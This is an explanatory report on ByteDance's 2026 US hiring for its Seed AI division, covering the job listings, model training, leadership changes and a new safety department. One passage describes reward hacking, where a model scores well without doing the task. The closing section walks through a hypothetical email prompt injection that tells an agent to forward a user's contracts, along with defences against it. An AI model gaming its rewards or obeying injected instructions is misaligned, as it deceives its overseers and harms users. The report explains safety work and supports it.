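# ByteDance's nearly 100 US job openings in its Seed AI division, February 2026

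## ByteDance, its Seed division and the February 2026 report

On 19 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, was advertising nearly 100 US jobs in Seed, its artificial intelligence division. The openings, listed on ByteDance's careers page, were in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, where TikTok also has large offices. The date comes from Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026). The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the full text as *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*.

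A job opening may lead to one hire, several or none, and Bloomberg did not report how many people had joined.

Bloomberg highlighted four kinds of work in the postings. Some jobs involved "producing international data" for ByteDance's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Others involved improving the company's text, image and video generators. Jobs in Seed Edge, a research programme, involved building models with "human-like learning abilities". The science jobs were for people with backgrounds in biology, physics and chemistry, who would work on models to help ByteDance discover and design drugs.

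ByteDance did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the jobs, though a spokesperson did send an email about Seedance 2.0, a video generator that had drawn legal threats from Hollywood studios that month. Bloomberg described the openings as an effort to compete with the leading American AI companies. This was the reporters' plausible interpretation of the postings, as ByteDance had not announced such a plan. The timing also drew attention because ByteDance had closed a deal a few weeks earlier to sell parts of TikTok's US business to non-Chinese owners.

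### What ByteDance sells

Most of ByteDance's business is in apps that recommend content to users. Its biggest in China is Douyin, the domestic counterpart of TikTok. QuestMobile, a Chinese market research firm, put Douyin at 1.029 billion monthly users in its ranking for the first half of 2026, behind only the messaging app WeChat, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Douyin's main lines of business are e-commerce, local services such as restaurant deals, and advertising, according to 虎嗅网's *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血* (2026). ByteDance also runs the news app Toutiao, a novel-reading app, and Hongguo, an app for very short serial dramas with 368 million monthly users.

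Abroad, ByteDance runs TikTok, the video editor CapCut and TikTok Shop, the shopping business inside TikTok. Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) reports that overseas revenue rose by nearly 50% in 2025, while domestic revenue rose by nearly 20%. It puts the overseas share of revenue at more than 30%, up from 25% a year before. Well over half of revenue still comes from China. Sales at TikTok Shop grew by almost 70%, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

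AI sold as a separate product brings in a small share of ByteDance's revenue. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that by July 2026 the company was making about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese firm had disclosed. Contrary Research puts ByteDance's total revenue for the first quarter of 2025 alone at about $43 billion. At that quarterly rate, AI would account for roughly 2 or 3% of annual revenue, though the two figures cover different periods. Seed's American openings were therefore in a part of ByteDance that matters far more to its plans than to its present income.

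### What Seed makes

ByteDance set up Seed in 2023 to do AI research and build models. ByteDance's San Jose job advertisement, *Research Engineer Graduate (AI Training Systems & RL Infrastructure)*, describes Seed's work as covering robotics, AI for science, generated media, and language models that also handle images and sound. It lists laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. ByteDance counts more than 50 uses for Seed's technology, including the chatbot Doubao, the image and video app Jimeng and the programming tool TRAE. Outside businesses can buy access to the models through the cloud services Volcano Engine and BytePlus.

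Around the time of Bloomberg's report, ByteDance Seed listed six models on its website. Seed2.0 was the general language model, Seedance 2.0 made video and Seedream 5.0 Lite made images. The other three were for live interpreting, spoken conversation and music. Newer versions replaced several of them within the year. The later list on Seed's *Infrastructures* page includes Seed2.1, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro. Seed's teams cover language models, computing infrastructure, vision, speech, science, robotics, "responsible AI", and a combination of interactive systems and simulated worlds.

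Doubao is an app, and Seed is the division that builds the models behind it. ByteDance also sells those models under the Doubao name, and the division itself appears as "Doubao (Seed)" in some older job advertisements.

Grace Shao, an analyst of China's AI sector, told Fortune that ByteDance's strength lay in images and video, not traditional language models. ByteDance's leaders also seem to have been uneasy about its language models. In December 2026 the chief executive, Liang Rubo, took direct control of Seed as the company tried to catch up with the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division*.

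The chatbot's popularity does not reflect that unease. In September 2026, 419 million people used Doubao, compared with 158 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek, according to the latest QuestMobile figures in 杨 (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. QuestMobile's report for the first half of the year, which TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) summarised in July, put Doubao at 382 million, Qwen at 167 million and DeepSeek at 130 million. Doubao gained 37 million users between the two reports, while both of its nearest rivals lost users. Doubao's average user opened it 72 times in September and spent a little over two hours in it.

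Daily use is less certain. QuestMobile put Doubao's daily users at 181 million on 30 September. A week earlier, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao's general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), which drew on the Chinese outlet LatePost, had put the number above 200 million. TechNode gave neither a date nor a method for its figure, and use varies from day to day, so both figures may be right. The evidence supports only a rough range of 180 to 200 million.

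### From raw text to a chatbot

ByteDance's job advertisements use many technical terms without explaining them. A *foundation model* is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. A *language model* is a foundation model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. A model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Seed's researchers have published experiments on models with millions to more than 100 billion parameters. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes a reported plan for a model with 5 trillion.

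It is easiest to see how these fit together by following one model through its training. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that can, among other things, help people cook. (The case is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

The developer starts with raw text, which includes recipe sites, cookbooks, forum threads and an enormous amount of writing about everything else. Engineers remove duplicates, spam, and web page menus and buttons, and a program splits the rest into tokens.

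*Pretraining* comes next. It is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict all this data. The model receives the start of a passage, say "boil the rice for twelve", and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Engineers commonly measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "minutes" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9; at 0.5, it would be about 0.7. An algorithm works out how to shift each parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this on further stretches of text, through trillions of tokens. Nobody gives the model a grammar or a list of facts, but it picks up a good deal of both because they make the next token easier to predict.

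In November 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI staff that data was the main bottleneck and that Seed's pretraining datasets were still clearly smaller than those of the top foreign developers, according to 李 (2026), in *梁汝波亲自挂帅大模型！字节跳动，组织架构调整*. Zhang thought ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not draw level before 2029 or 2030. His remark about data came nine months after Bloomberg's report and was about the size of the datasets, not the countries they came from, but it makes the American openings for people to produce "international data" easier to understand.

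A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If a user asks how long to boil rice, it may produce three more questions about rice, because one question often follows another on a forum page. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behavior using examples, preferences and rewards. To make a cooking chatbot, for example, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model trains on them until it replies in the same way. Other people then choose the better of two replies, over many pairs. The developer can use their choices to train a second model to score new replies, which costs much less than paying a person to judge each one.

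Those scores are used in *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. Suppose a recipe uses 300 grams of rice for four people and the user wants to feed six. The right amount is 450 grams, which a short program can check. If the model makes eight attempts and three reach 450, those three score 1 and the other five score 0. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the working in the three successful attempts becomes more likely. In its San Jose advertisement for training-systems engineers, ByteDance calls making the attempts "rollout generation" and adjusting the model "policy optimization".

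Scoring is delicate because a model can find ways to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In an April 2025 paper on ByteDance Seed's website, Seed's researchers compared several scoring methods and found that programs that check the answer to a reasoning problem resisted reward hacking best. A model acting as judge came next, provided it had the correct answer to compare with. Both methods suit the question about 450 grams of rice, but they are less help with a request to make a recipe sound appetising, which has no correct answer. This is one reason developers still need people to write and judge examples.

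Finally, engineers put the finished model on servers and connect it to an app. Each time someone types a question, the model generates a reply token by token. Engineers call this *inference*, and each reply takes computing power. In an app as large as Doubao, even a slightly faster model saves a lot of computing power, and some of Seed's American jobs are for engineers who work only on speeding up inference.

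### Seed in America before 2026

ByteDance had been advertising Seed research jobs in the United States for some time before the openings that Bloomberg counted, and the earlier advertisements were much like the later ones. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Foundation Model)* was for people with new doctorates to start in San Jose in 2025. Its *Student Researcher* was for students still working on a doctorate, also in San Jose in 2025, and in it ByteDance already described the division as having "labs and researcher roles in China, Singapore, and the US".

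On 31 October 2025, ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025) also advertised for a San Jose researcher to find better ways of testing language models. A week later, ByteDance's *Research Scientist in LLM Foundation Models (reasoning, planning & agent)* (2025) advertised for another researcher to work on reasoning, planning and "agents", meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps. Individual advertisements don't show how fast the number of openings grew, and Bloomberg had no earlier total to compare with its own. They do show that Bloomberg was describing a build-up at existing laboratories.

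In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and the food delivery company Meituan, were recruiting AI researchers in Silicon Valley, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up Silicon Valley AI Talent Hunt* (2024). PYMNTS's summary of the report, *China Turns to Silicon Valley to Bolster Homegrown AI Firms*, said ByteDance had the strongest foothold of the group, with several teams working on different products. A year later Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that ByteDance had several AI project teams in the United States that worked with colleagues in China and Singapore. Zhang also reported that more than 800 of TikTok's American employees had left since July 2024, roughly a tenth of them for Meta.

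## What the job listings show and what they leave open

Bloomberg counted nearly 100 openings that ByteDance was advertising at a single point in time. The count is a poor guide to how many people the company would hire, because one advertisement often doesn't mean exactly one job.

Suppose a company advertises for three engineers on one team in a single listing, and for one researcher in two listings because the researcher could work in either San Jose or Seattle. Its careers page shows three openings for four jobs. If the company then cancels the engineering team but hires the researcher, the three openings lead to one hire.

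Monster, a job site, has carried a ByteDance advertisement in San Jose for a "Lead Product Manager (Multiple Positions)", though that job was not in Seed. ByteDance has also put several jobs on one visa form. Ellis' *ByteDance Inc. — H-1B Visa Sponsorship Data* (2026), a compilation of US Labor Department records, lists 4,426 applications from the company since 2017, covering 5,654 positions.

Some vacancies may have been listed twice. ByteDance advertised a training-systems job for new graduates once in San Jose and once in Seattle, under different codes. A job site carried two copies, with different pay ranges, of ByteDance's advertisement for a *Product Manager, LLM Data Acquisition and Production*, who would manage the production of Seed's training data. ByteDance also advertised a language-model research job starting in 2027 twice, once for people with new doctorates and once for people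 with bachelor's or master's degrees. Only ByteDance knows whether each pair stands for one vacancy or two, and Bloomberg did not explain how it had treated such cases.

### A San Jose listing that stayed up for months

New Seed jobs can be hard to tell from old ones, as one advertisement shows. The investment firm TCV's job board carried ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)-Seed*, based in San Jose, with the label "Posted 6+ months ago". Another investor, Coatue, had the same listing on its board, under the same number, as *Research Scientist in Large Language Model(Seed-LLM)* (2025) and dated it 6 November 2025. If that date is right, the listing was already 15 weeks old when Bloomberg published its report, and TCV's board was still showing it in May 2026 or later.

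The listing's date of 6 November 2025 may be wrong. Two other ByteDance listings on TCV's board have the same date, one for a researcher in San Jose working on reasoning and agents and the other, ByteDance's *Software Engineer, ML System Architecture* (2025), for an engineer in Seattle. ByteDance may have published all three that day, but it seems more likely that the boards imported a batch of listings then, in which case ByteDance could have been advertising the jobs for some time already.

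ByteDance's own careers site lists the San Jose job with this title under the code A154704, with a rewritten description. ByteDance removed the mention of its preference for winners of programming contests, added memory and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) to the team's interests, and raised the pay range. Games Jobs Direct, a video game industry job board, listed this version as ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)-Seed* (2026), dated 16 April 2026. Anyone who saw only that page would think the job was new.

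ByteDance may have struggled to fill a single vacancy, or it may have filled one and opened another. It may also keep the advertisement up permanently and hire whenever a good candidate applies. The last explanation fits the description best, though this is a guess based on its wording, which covers almost everything a language-model team does, from preparing data to looking for future uses.

Listings can also stay online after a job is no longer open. In March 2025 ByteDance's careers site still had a page for *AI Research Scientist Graduate, Large Language Model (Applied Machine Learning)*, a job in another team whose last possible start date was 12 August 2024. TCV's job board still listed ByteDance's *Research Scientist, LLM Model Evaluation(Seed), PhD Graduates*, for people starting in 2025, more than six months after it was posted. Some of the roles Bloomberg counted may therefore no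 longer have been open, although there is no way to tell how many.

### The "launch" of Seed Edge

One detail in Bloomberg's report can be checked against older job advertisements. In the text The Star reprinted, Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance "is also launching the Seed Edge Research Initiative", its programme for long-term research, and quoted a job posting about the programme's purpose.

ByteDance had announced the launch of its Seed Edge programme 13 months earlier, in *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (23 January 2025). TechNode covered the news in *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (24 January 2025), drawing on LatePost.

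The word "launching" very probably came from the advertisements. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Edge Research Project for General Intelligence)* (2025), which a job site posted on 18 April 2025 for a job in San Jose, includes the words "we are launching the Seed Edge Research Initiative". That wording was already three months out of date. The next sentence contains the exact description that Bloomberg quoted ten months later. ByteDance used the same paragraph to advertise for experienced researchers in Seattle and San Jose, and for interns.

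Other websites then made it look newer. On 9 February 2026, ten days before Bloomberg's report, the internship site Internexxus published *AI Research Intern, Seed Edge Initiative* (2026), which reworked ByteDance's text and opened with "We are thrilled to announce the launch". The site posted it again three days later.

Companies often reuse the opening paragraphs of their job advertisements and have little reason to update them, so a phrase like "We are launching" may be out of date. Such a phrase is news only if it is missing from older copies, which takes a few minutes to check when those copies exist.

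Bloomberg quoted the phrase "producing international data", which ByteDance had already used on 9 October 2025 in a Los Angeles advertisement, *LLM Training Operation Analyst* (2025). Bloomberg also wrote that ByteDance had been "ramping up" its work in science, and quoted one current listing as support. A single listing can show that ByteDance wanted scientists, but showing an increase requires counts from two different times. Bloomberg's reporters may have had evidence that they did not print. Their total of nearly 100 open roles does not depend on any of these phrases.

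### The openings by city, team and level

Bloomberg did not publish the list of jobs behind its total. A partial sample of 33 Seed listings from roughly the same period comes from ByteDance's careers site and various job boards. The sample does not reproduce Bloomberg's count, and some of the listings appeared after its report.

The sample includes advertisements dated between October 2025 and May 2026, and jobs for interns and graduates starting in 2026 or 2027. It also includes four undated listings for experienced staff, which could be older. Copies of the same listing count once, but a job that ByteDance listed in two cities or at two levels counts twice. "Experienced" means any job not reserved for students or new graduates.

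| Kind of work | City | Interns | New graduates | Experienced | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training and computing systems | Seattle | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Training and computing systems | San Jose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Language models | San Jose | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Language models | Not shown | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Image, video and multimodal models | San Jose | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Models for science | San Jose | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
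| Seed Edge | San Jose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Data for language models | Los Angeles | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data for language models | Not shown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All listings | | 6 | 13 | 14 | 33 |

The work differs by city. All 11 Seattle listings are for people who build the systems on which Seed trains and runs its models. One, ByteDance's *Research Engineer* (2026), is for an engineer to speed up inference, and another is for an engineer to build the environments in which AI agents write and run code. San Jose has 17 listings, including nearly all of the research jobs, such as *Research Scientist, LLM Pretraining (Seed-LLM)* (2026), *Research Scientist in Code Generation, Seed-PhD Graduates* and *Research Scientist in Foundation Models for Science*. Both Los Angeles listings are for people who manage the production of training data.

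This split probably holds, at least roughly, for the full set of openings, because it fits ByteDance's descriptions of its teams. The exact proportions are less certain. Los Angeles was one of three cities that Bloomberg named, so two listings out of 33 may well understate its share. The sample also has no jobs in speech or robotics, although Seed has teams for both.

Interns and new graduates account for 19 of the 33 listings, but the sampling exaggerates ByteDance's preference for young researchers. ByteDance puts a start year in the titles of most student and graduate jobs, so these are easy to date, while undated jobs for experienced people are easier to miss. It also splits graduate recruitment by year and degree, so one team's search can produce several listings. Two of the 13 graduate listings are for people with bachelor's or master's degrees, including ByteDance's *Research Scientist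 in AI Foundation Model Infrastructure* (2026). Almost all the rest are for new PhD graduates.

The total of 33 depends on how the listings are counted. Counting every copy would raise it to 43. For example, Games Jobs Direct listed the Seattle infrastructure job for 2027 graduates on 3 May 2026, then listed it again under the same code on 21 May, labelled "New". Merging jobs that ByteDance listed at more than one level would bring the total below 30. Bloomberg worked from ByteDance's own site, so copies on other websites should not have affected its figure, but its treatment of cities and levels could have.

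Job boards also add labels, some of them wrong. One site listed a minimum of three years' experience for a Seed science job meant for people just finishing a doctorate. Another, Simplify, stated on ByteDance's *LLM Training Operation Coding Analyst* (2025) listing that the company does not sponsor H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. But ByteDance filed 1,157 applications in 2025 towards H-1B visas and two similar ones, according to Ellis. The table therefore follows the titles and ByteDance's own text where a board's labels differ.

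### Epoch AI's study of Chinese job postings

Four months after Bloomberg's report, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, collected job listings more systematically and on a larger scale. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It compares them with four leading US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison of experience uses a single snapshot of the companies' careers sites from 23 June 2026.

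The most striking difference was in required experience. The Chinese companies asked for a minimum of 1.6 years on average, and the US companies for 5.5. When a posting gave a range, the researchers used the lower end.

Much of the gap depends on postings that give no figure. In one note, the researchers say they counted these as requiring zero years. In their chart note, they say they counted only campus recruitment postings as zero and left out the rest. The two rules could give different averages, and it is unclear which one produced the 1.6. Among postings with an explicit figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the US average was still 5.5.

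If the Chinese postings that gave a figure averaged 3.4 years, they must make up about 47% of all the Chinese postings for the overall average to be 1.6. Slightly more than half must therefore have been counted as zeros. Because the zeros lower the average this much, the safer finding is a gap of about two years. Chinese companies also appear to advertise far more jobs with no experience requirement.

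Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Chinese institutions. The government urges universities to treat campus recruitment as the main route into work, and campus postings made up nearly 20% of the open engineering roles at the Chinese companies. ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. The many student and graduate jobs in Seed's US listings look like an extension of this practice, but Epoch's study does not test this because it gives no separate figures for ByteDance's US jobs.

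Among the Chinese companies' postings that named a location, 93% included Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% included Beijing. About 85% of the US developers' postings were in San Francisco. Bloomberg found ByteDance's US openings in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, so they fit neither pattern.

The 93% also suggests that Epoch's collection missed many of Seed's nearly 100 US openings, or that ByteDance had closed them by June. The remaining 7% is at most 112 postings. These would have to include every job in other Chinese cities and every job based only abroad, including MiniMax's 16 openings in San Francisco and its openings in ten or so other places. That leaves little room for the Seed jobs.

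Epoch's researchers drew more reliable conclusions when they used the postings to learn what kinds of work the companies wanted done. They looked for eight areas of work and found ByteDance advertising in seven, including robotics, science and wearable devices. DeepSeek advertised in two. One ByteDance posting was for an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. A Seed posting gave priority to people who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Together, these two postings are good evidence that ByteDance was using Nvidia chips and exploring alternatives. As the researchers point out, such postings do not show how far a company has moved from Nvidia to Chinese chips.

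### Whether ByteDance filled the jobs

No public evidence shows how many of the openings led to hires. ByteDance seems to have published no figure for Seed's American staff since Bloomberg's report. No one appears to have counted the openings again either, which might at least have shown whether the total rose or fell.

TCV's job board marked two Seattle jobs as "no longer accepting applications". One was to build systems for training agents, and the other was to keep training systems reliable. Games Jobs Direct had listed the reliability job with a date of 2 April 2026, so ByteDance probably closed it after that. ByteDance may have filled the jobs, but an employer can also close a listing because it has lost the budget, changed its plans or decided to rewrite the advertisement.

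Research papers don't help much either. Seed already had American laboratories before February 2026, so a US-based author on a later paper may have joined years earlier. No public record appears to link an author to one of the openings Bloomberg counted.

The best evidence comes from visa filings. Before an employer petitions for an H-1B visa, it must file an application with the Labor Department that gives the job title, workplace and pay. Of the roughly 100 ByteDance applications in Ellis' data dated between 14 May and 23 June 2026, two name Seed, both for research scientists in San Jose. One, dated 8 June, has the same job title as the language-model listing that stayed up for months, and its salary falls within the pay range in the rewritten version of that listing. The other, dated 9 June, is for a "Research Scientist - Seed". Seven more are for a "Research Scientist" with no team named,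 and some of those could be Seed jobs.

The department certified both Seed applications, so ByteDance probably had a particular person in mind for each job. Neither application proves a new hire, because employers must also file when they extend the visa of someone who already works for them, and certification comes before the government decides on the visa itself. Seed also employs Americans and permanent residents, who don't need such a filing.

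The company-wide totals show no surge. ByteDance filed 1,242 applications in 2024, 1,157 in 2025 and 482 by late June 2026, a slightly slower pace than in 2025. But these totals include many jobs in advertising and online shopping, so even 100 new researchers at Seed could easily go unnoticed in them.

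## Who runs Seed and where its American staff fit

Seed has had three heads since ByteDance set it up in 2023. The first was Zhu Wenjia, a longtime ByteDance manager. Wu Yonghui, who came from Google, was in charge by October 2025. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, took over on 8 December 2026.

### Zhu Wenjia and Wu Yonghui

Before 2023, ByteDance did much of its AI research in AI Lab, a unit it had founded in 2016. Much of the lab's work served apps such as Toutiao and Douyin. About 100 people in the unit worked on language, but only about ten of them worked on large language models, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, which drew on LatePost. ByteDance then created Seed to build foundation models and put it under Zhu, who had joined the company in 2015 and had once run Toutiao.

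Wu arrived in February 2025 after almost 17 years at Google, where he worked on search ranking, machine translation and the Gemini models. He initially led only part of Seed. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that Wu would lead basic research while Zhu kept the work on applications, and that both would report to Liang. Several technical leaders moved from Zhu's group to Wu's. Around the same time, AI Lab's remaining teams in science, robotics and responsible AI joined Seed. The science jobs that Bloomberg noticed a year later therefore probably continue research that began elsewhere in the company.

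Wu interviewed more than 100 core researchers and found talented people whose groups worked poorly together. ByteDance had let teams try rival approaches, then backed the ones that worked. That suits early research, but a large model needs data, algorithms and computing systems from several teams, and a fault in any of them can delay the training run. Wu pushed the groups to share data and code, and some teams that had met every three months began to report monthly. Seed sorted its work into three levels: Edge for long-term research, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one.

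Zhu began reporting to Wu in October 2025. Wu was promoted to head of Seed that month, according to 虎嗅网, so he was in charge when Bloomberg counted the openings.

Seed still had difficulties under the new arrangements. In the second half of 2025, training of the next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months changing its design and data. Gu Quanquan, who left ByteDance in June 2026, told LatePost that some technical solutions had been available for months, and that the team settled on the original proposal after long discussion and testing. This is one former employee's account, though it fits what Wu had heard in his interviews.

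### The regrouping of August 2026

In August 2026 Seed's foundation-model team reportedly regrouped into four departments, which TechNode listed. Pretrain Data combined the people who had been preparing pretraining data separately for text, code, images and speech. Horizon RL brought together some of the reinforcement-learning researchers. The other two do post-training. Product Posttrain-Work, under Qin Yujia, covers office tasks, programming and agents, while Product Posttrain-Chat, under Zhu, covers conversation in consumer apps. Qin had joined two years earlier through the Top Seed programme.

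According to media reports that 李 summarised, the aim was to concentrate resources on training very large models. The reported plan for a model of more than 5 trillion parameters dates from the same weeks. Separate text and image teams can each build a good dataset, but a single model that handles both needs one dataset with the right mixture.

In October, Seed set up a safety department, and Seed's head of model evaluation, Huang Wenhao, reportedly left, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*. In November, DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Seed had absorbed the engineers behind Volcano Ark, the service through which outside businesses use ByteDance's models. The salespeople stayed in the cloud business.

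All of this happened after Bloomberg's report, so the team names in the February advertisements may no longer match Seed's structure. A researcher who applied to one team in spring could have been working in another by winter.

### Liang Rubo takes over

Liang announced the December change in a letter to all staff, which 凤凰网科技 published. He made himself head of the "Seed Model" department and listed nine people who would report to him: Wu Yonghui, Xiang Liang, Li Chenggang, Tang Shengyu, Qin Yujia, Shi Guang, Wang Yuxuan, Zhu Wenjia and Adam Wang.

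The Information described this as taking over all of Seed. That is probably right, since "Seed Model" also appears in the names of the safety and Volcano Ark units. It is less clear whether the department includes every part of Seed, such as robotics and science.

信報's *字節跳動CEO梁汝波親自執掌AI部門* reported that Wu would stay and now report to Liang, but Wu had reported to Liang since joining. He lost his position above the others, and Zhu, who had reported to him for a year, became his equal again.

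Zhou Chang goes by Shi Guang inside ByteDance, according to 虎嗅网. He joined from Alibaba in 2024 and later oversaw image and video generation. On 1 December, 雷峰网 found conflicting reports about whether he was leaving to start a company. A week later, Liang gave him a second responsibility in a letter, developing new AI businesses.

Liang presented the reorganisation as a return to ByteDance's early years, when it organised its core business by function, such as engineering or algorithms, and avoided self-contained business units. Expansion and "other complex challenges" had since led to compromises, he wrote. He mainly argued that recommendation apps and newer products such as Doubao and Jimeng now all work by turning large amounts of computation into intelligence, so they can share computing resources, models, data and account systems. He also expected specialists to gain more expertise in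 functional teams, and costs to fall as products reuse the same technology. He cited Apple and the chipmaker TSMC as companies that emphasise this structure.

These are reasons for reorganising all of ByteDance. Liang gave no specific reason for heading the model department himself when Wu was already doing so.

Journalists have offered their own explanations. The Information saw an attempt to catch up with Chinese rivals. A commentator published on 虎嗅网 guessed that the cause was Seed's weak results over the past year. 虎嗅网's own business writer took the chief executive's involvement as a sign that the company was making AI models its top project.

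The catching-up explanation has the most support. It fits Zhang Yiming's remarks to AI staff in November about how far behind Seed was. According to 李, ByteDance had also refused to improve its models quickly through distillation, which means training them on the output of other developers' models. Its leaders evidently knew about the gap and had chosen a slow way to close it. That does not show that they blamed Wu, who kept a senior job.

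Zhang may also have more influence over Seed than the reporting lines indicate. The investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang spends half his time on Seed, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*. Xu was using Zhang as an example to persuade another company's chief executive to do less day-to-day management, so the figure is probably rough.

### Which teams are in America, and who leads them

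ByteDance's job listings are the best guide to which Seed teams have American posts. In the sample, systems jobs are mainly in Seattle, most research jobs are in San Jose and data-management jobs are in Los Angeles. The safety department added San Jose posts in October. The sample has no speech or robotics jobs, but it is too small to show that those teams have no American staff.

Neither Liang's letter nor the press coverage of it includes office locations for his nine direct reports, so any of them could work in the United States. Three of the names appear in Latin script in the letter (Yonghui Wu, Wang Yuxuan and Adam Wang), but these look like the names people chose for the company's internal software and don't indicate where they live.

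Their careers don't show which country they work in now, either. Wu spent most of his career at Google, and ByteDance has given important research jobs to other people from American companies. Jiang Lu, for example, left Google in 2024 to work on ByteDance's Seaweed video model, then went to Apple in 2025.

It is just as hard to tell whether American staff lead projects or join teams run by managers in China. TMTPost's 2025 mention of American project teams suggests that some US groups had their own projects, but it doesn't show who chose those projects or made the final decisions about them.

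Seed's August departments divide people by task, so researchers in San Jose and Beijing who work on pretraining data would presumably belong to the same department. If so, most American staff would be on international teams, and there would be no separate American Seed with its own head. Liang's letter fits this reading, since he wanted shared technical functions and reserved local autonomy mainly for running products and complying with the law. Important decisions about models would then go to Liang, wherever a project's leader is based.

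This is an inference from how ByteDance divides its staff into departments. An organisation chart with locations, or a job advertisement listing the manager's location, would be much better evidence, but neither seems to be public.

### Seed's size

Seed had about 1,000 people at the start of December 2026, according to 雷峰网, which cited its own information. ByteDance does not appear to have confirmed the number.

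It is also unclear who is counted in the figure. 雷峰网 calls Seed a research team of 1,000 people, but its description of the division also covers people who build training systems and process data. The total may or may not include interns, contractors or the Volcano Ark engineers who had joined days earlier, and it is not broken down by country.

If ByteDance had filled each of the nearly 100 openings Bloomberg reported and every hire had stayed, those recruits would make up roughly a tenth of Seed. If the 1,000 figure for Seed's size includes only researchers, their share of the whole division would be smaller.

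The effect on the American laboratories could be much bigger. ByteDance has not published how many people Seed had in the United States before the hiring, so the openings could represent anything from steady growth to a major expansion. As hypothetical examples, 100 recruits would double a staff of 100 but increase a staff of 400 by a quarter.

### The Alignment & Preparedness department

Seed's newest research department, "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", is the clearest case of one team recruiting in both countries. The state-backed Chinese newspaper The Paper reported an internal email about the department on 13 October 2026. Yan Lin heads it and at that point reported to Wu, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*. The next day Seed publicly advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026).

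Ten people would be about 1% of Seed. ByteDance did not allocate the ten posts to specific cities, so San Jose could get most of them or none. Singapore, where Seed also has a laboratory, was not one of the cities listed.

Seed moved its whole Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team into the department, as 吕 (2026) also reported in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*. The number of people who moved is not public.

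*Alignment* here means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and safety limits. *Preparedness* means getting ready for dangers that may appear as models become more capable. ByteDance's examples include helping someone to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department's work has three parts:

- **Safety rules and evaluation.** Researchers write down how a model should behave, build tests of whether it does, and improve its ability to recognise and resist risks.
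- **Safety training at every stage.** They look for better methods in pretraining, in reinforcement learning and in the stages between, and set models to attack and defend against one another automatically.
- **Unknown risks.** They look for training that carries over to situations nobody anticipated, and for ways to monitor a model, block a harmful action and trace its cause.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to a stranger. The safety rules would require the agent to treat text inside an email as information and never as an order. An evaluation could test this by running the agent on 200 inboxes with hidden instructions and counting how often it forwards something. If it does so 30 times, the failure rate is 15%.

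Training would then try to lower that rate. One model writes new hidden instructions, and the agent earns a reward for finishing the summary without obeying them. As the agent improves, the attacking model has to write subtler instructions, which become new training material. Some will still get through, so a separate monitor would stop any forwarding the user had not authorised and record which email caused it.

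Agents make this work more urgent because they can act on a mistake. In June 2026 Seed released Seed2.1, which can handle files, use tools, and write and run code. A month earlier, Chinese regulators had issued guidance requiring agents to stay within the permissions users give them and to leave the final decision to users. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, 郑 points out that the department's duties overlap with this guidance but doubts that regulation alone explains why the department was created.

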